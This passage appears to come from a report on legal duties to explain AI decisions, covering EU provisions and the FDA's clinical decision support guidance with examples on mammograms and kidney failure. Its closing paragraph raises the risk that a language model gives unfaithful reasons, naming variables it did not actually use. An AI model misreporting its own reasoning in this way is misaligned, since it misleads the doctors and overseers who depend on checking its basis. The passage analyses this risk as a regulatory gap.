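An organization could explain the role of an AI system without knowing how the system works internally. A lender might write that the score counted for half of the decision, that a loan officer reviewed it and that the applicant's debts were too high. But if the officer nearly always follows the score, the main elements of the decision are inside the model, and the lender needs a faithful account of what produced the score. Counterfactuals or a readable model would then be the safest choices, as they are under the GDPR.

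*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the consumer organization BEUC, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That reading would bring Article 86 close to the Austrian ruling. Article 86 doesn't specify how detailed an explanation must be, so regulators and courts will have to decide.

Article 13 imposes a different duty, and developers could meet much of it without explaining individual predictions. Testing gives them error rates for different groups of patients and a list of conditions in which the model performs badly. A hospital could learn a great deal from this information about how to interpret the model's output.

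### When US doctors must be able to check the reasons

US law uses explanation to help decide which software needs regulation. Under a 2016 law, programs that advise health professionals don't count as medical devices, and so avoid oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if they meet four conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's nonbinding guidance, interprets these conditions. The fourth is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

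For this, the FDA recommends that the developer identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language how it produces recommendations, what data it was based on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The professional should also receive relevant facts about the patient and be told about any missing data. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary.

One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and disclosed a summary of its performance. It still fails the fourth condition because the doctor can't tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

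Software that compares a patient with published treatment guidelines meets the FDA's standard much more easily. In the FDA's example for kidney failure, the program identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment and reports any missing information. A rule list could work the same way if doctors knew the medical evidence for each rule. An additive model could show exactly which variables were most influential, but the developer would still have to describe the data and studies behind its graphs.

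Software that analyzes medical images fails the first condition whatever explanation accompanies it, so adding heat maps to an X-ray classifier doesn't qualify it for the exemption. The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and people rely more on automated advice under pressure. A sepsis alarm therefore remains a device even if its reasons are clear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't settled which decisions count as time-critical.

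A program that fails a condition isn't banned, but it remains a medical device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Under the US rule, developers can therefore use either alternative to post hoc explanation, by letting doctors check the basis of each recommendation or by submitting an opaque model to the kind of scrutiny that London and Ghassemi's group prefer.

Reasons written by a language model are a harder case. If they cite the patient's test results and a named guideline, a doctor can check the advice without knowing how the model arrived at it, and so use their own judgment, as the law intends. But the FDA's mammogram example also requires the variables that influenced the recommendation, and an unfaithful explanation would name the wrong ones. The guidance doesn't set a test for faithfulness. It mentions that some developers may need to run usability tests,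 which can show whether doctors understand the stated reasons but not whether the model used them.
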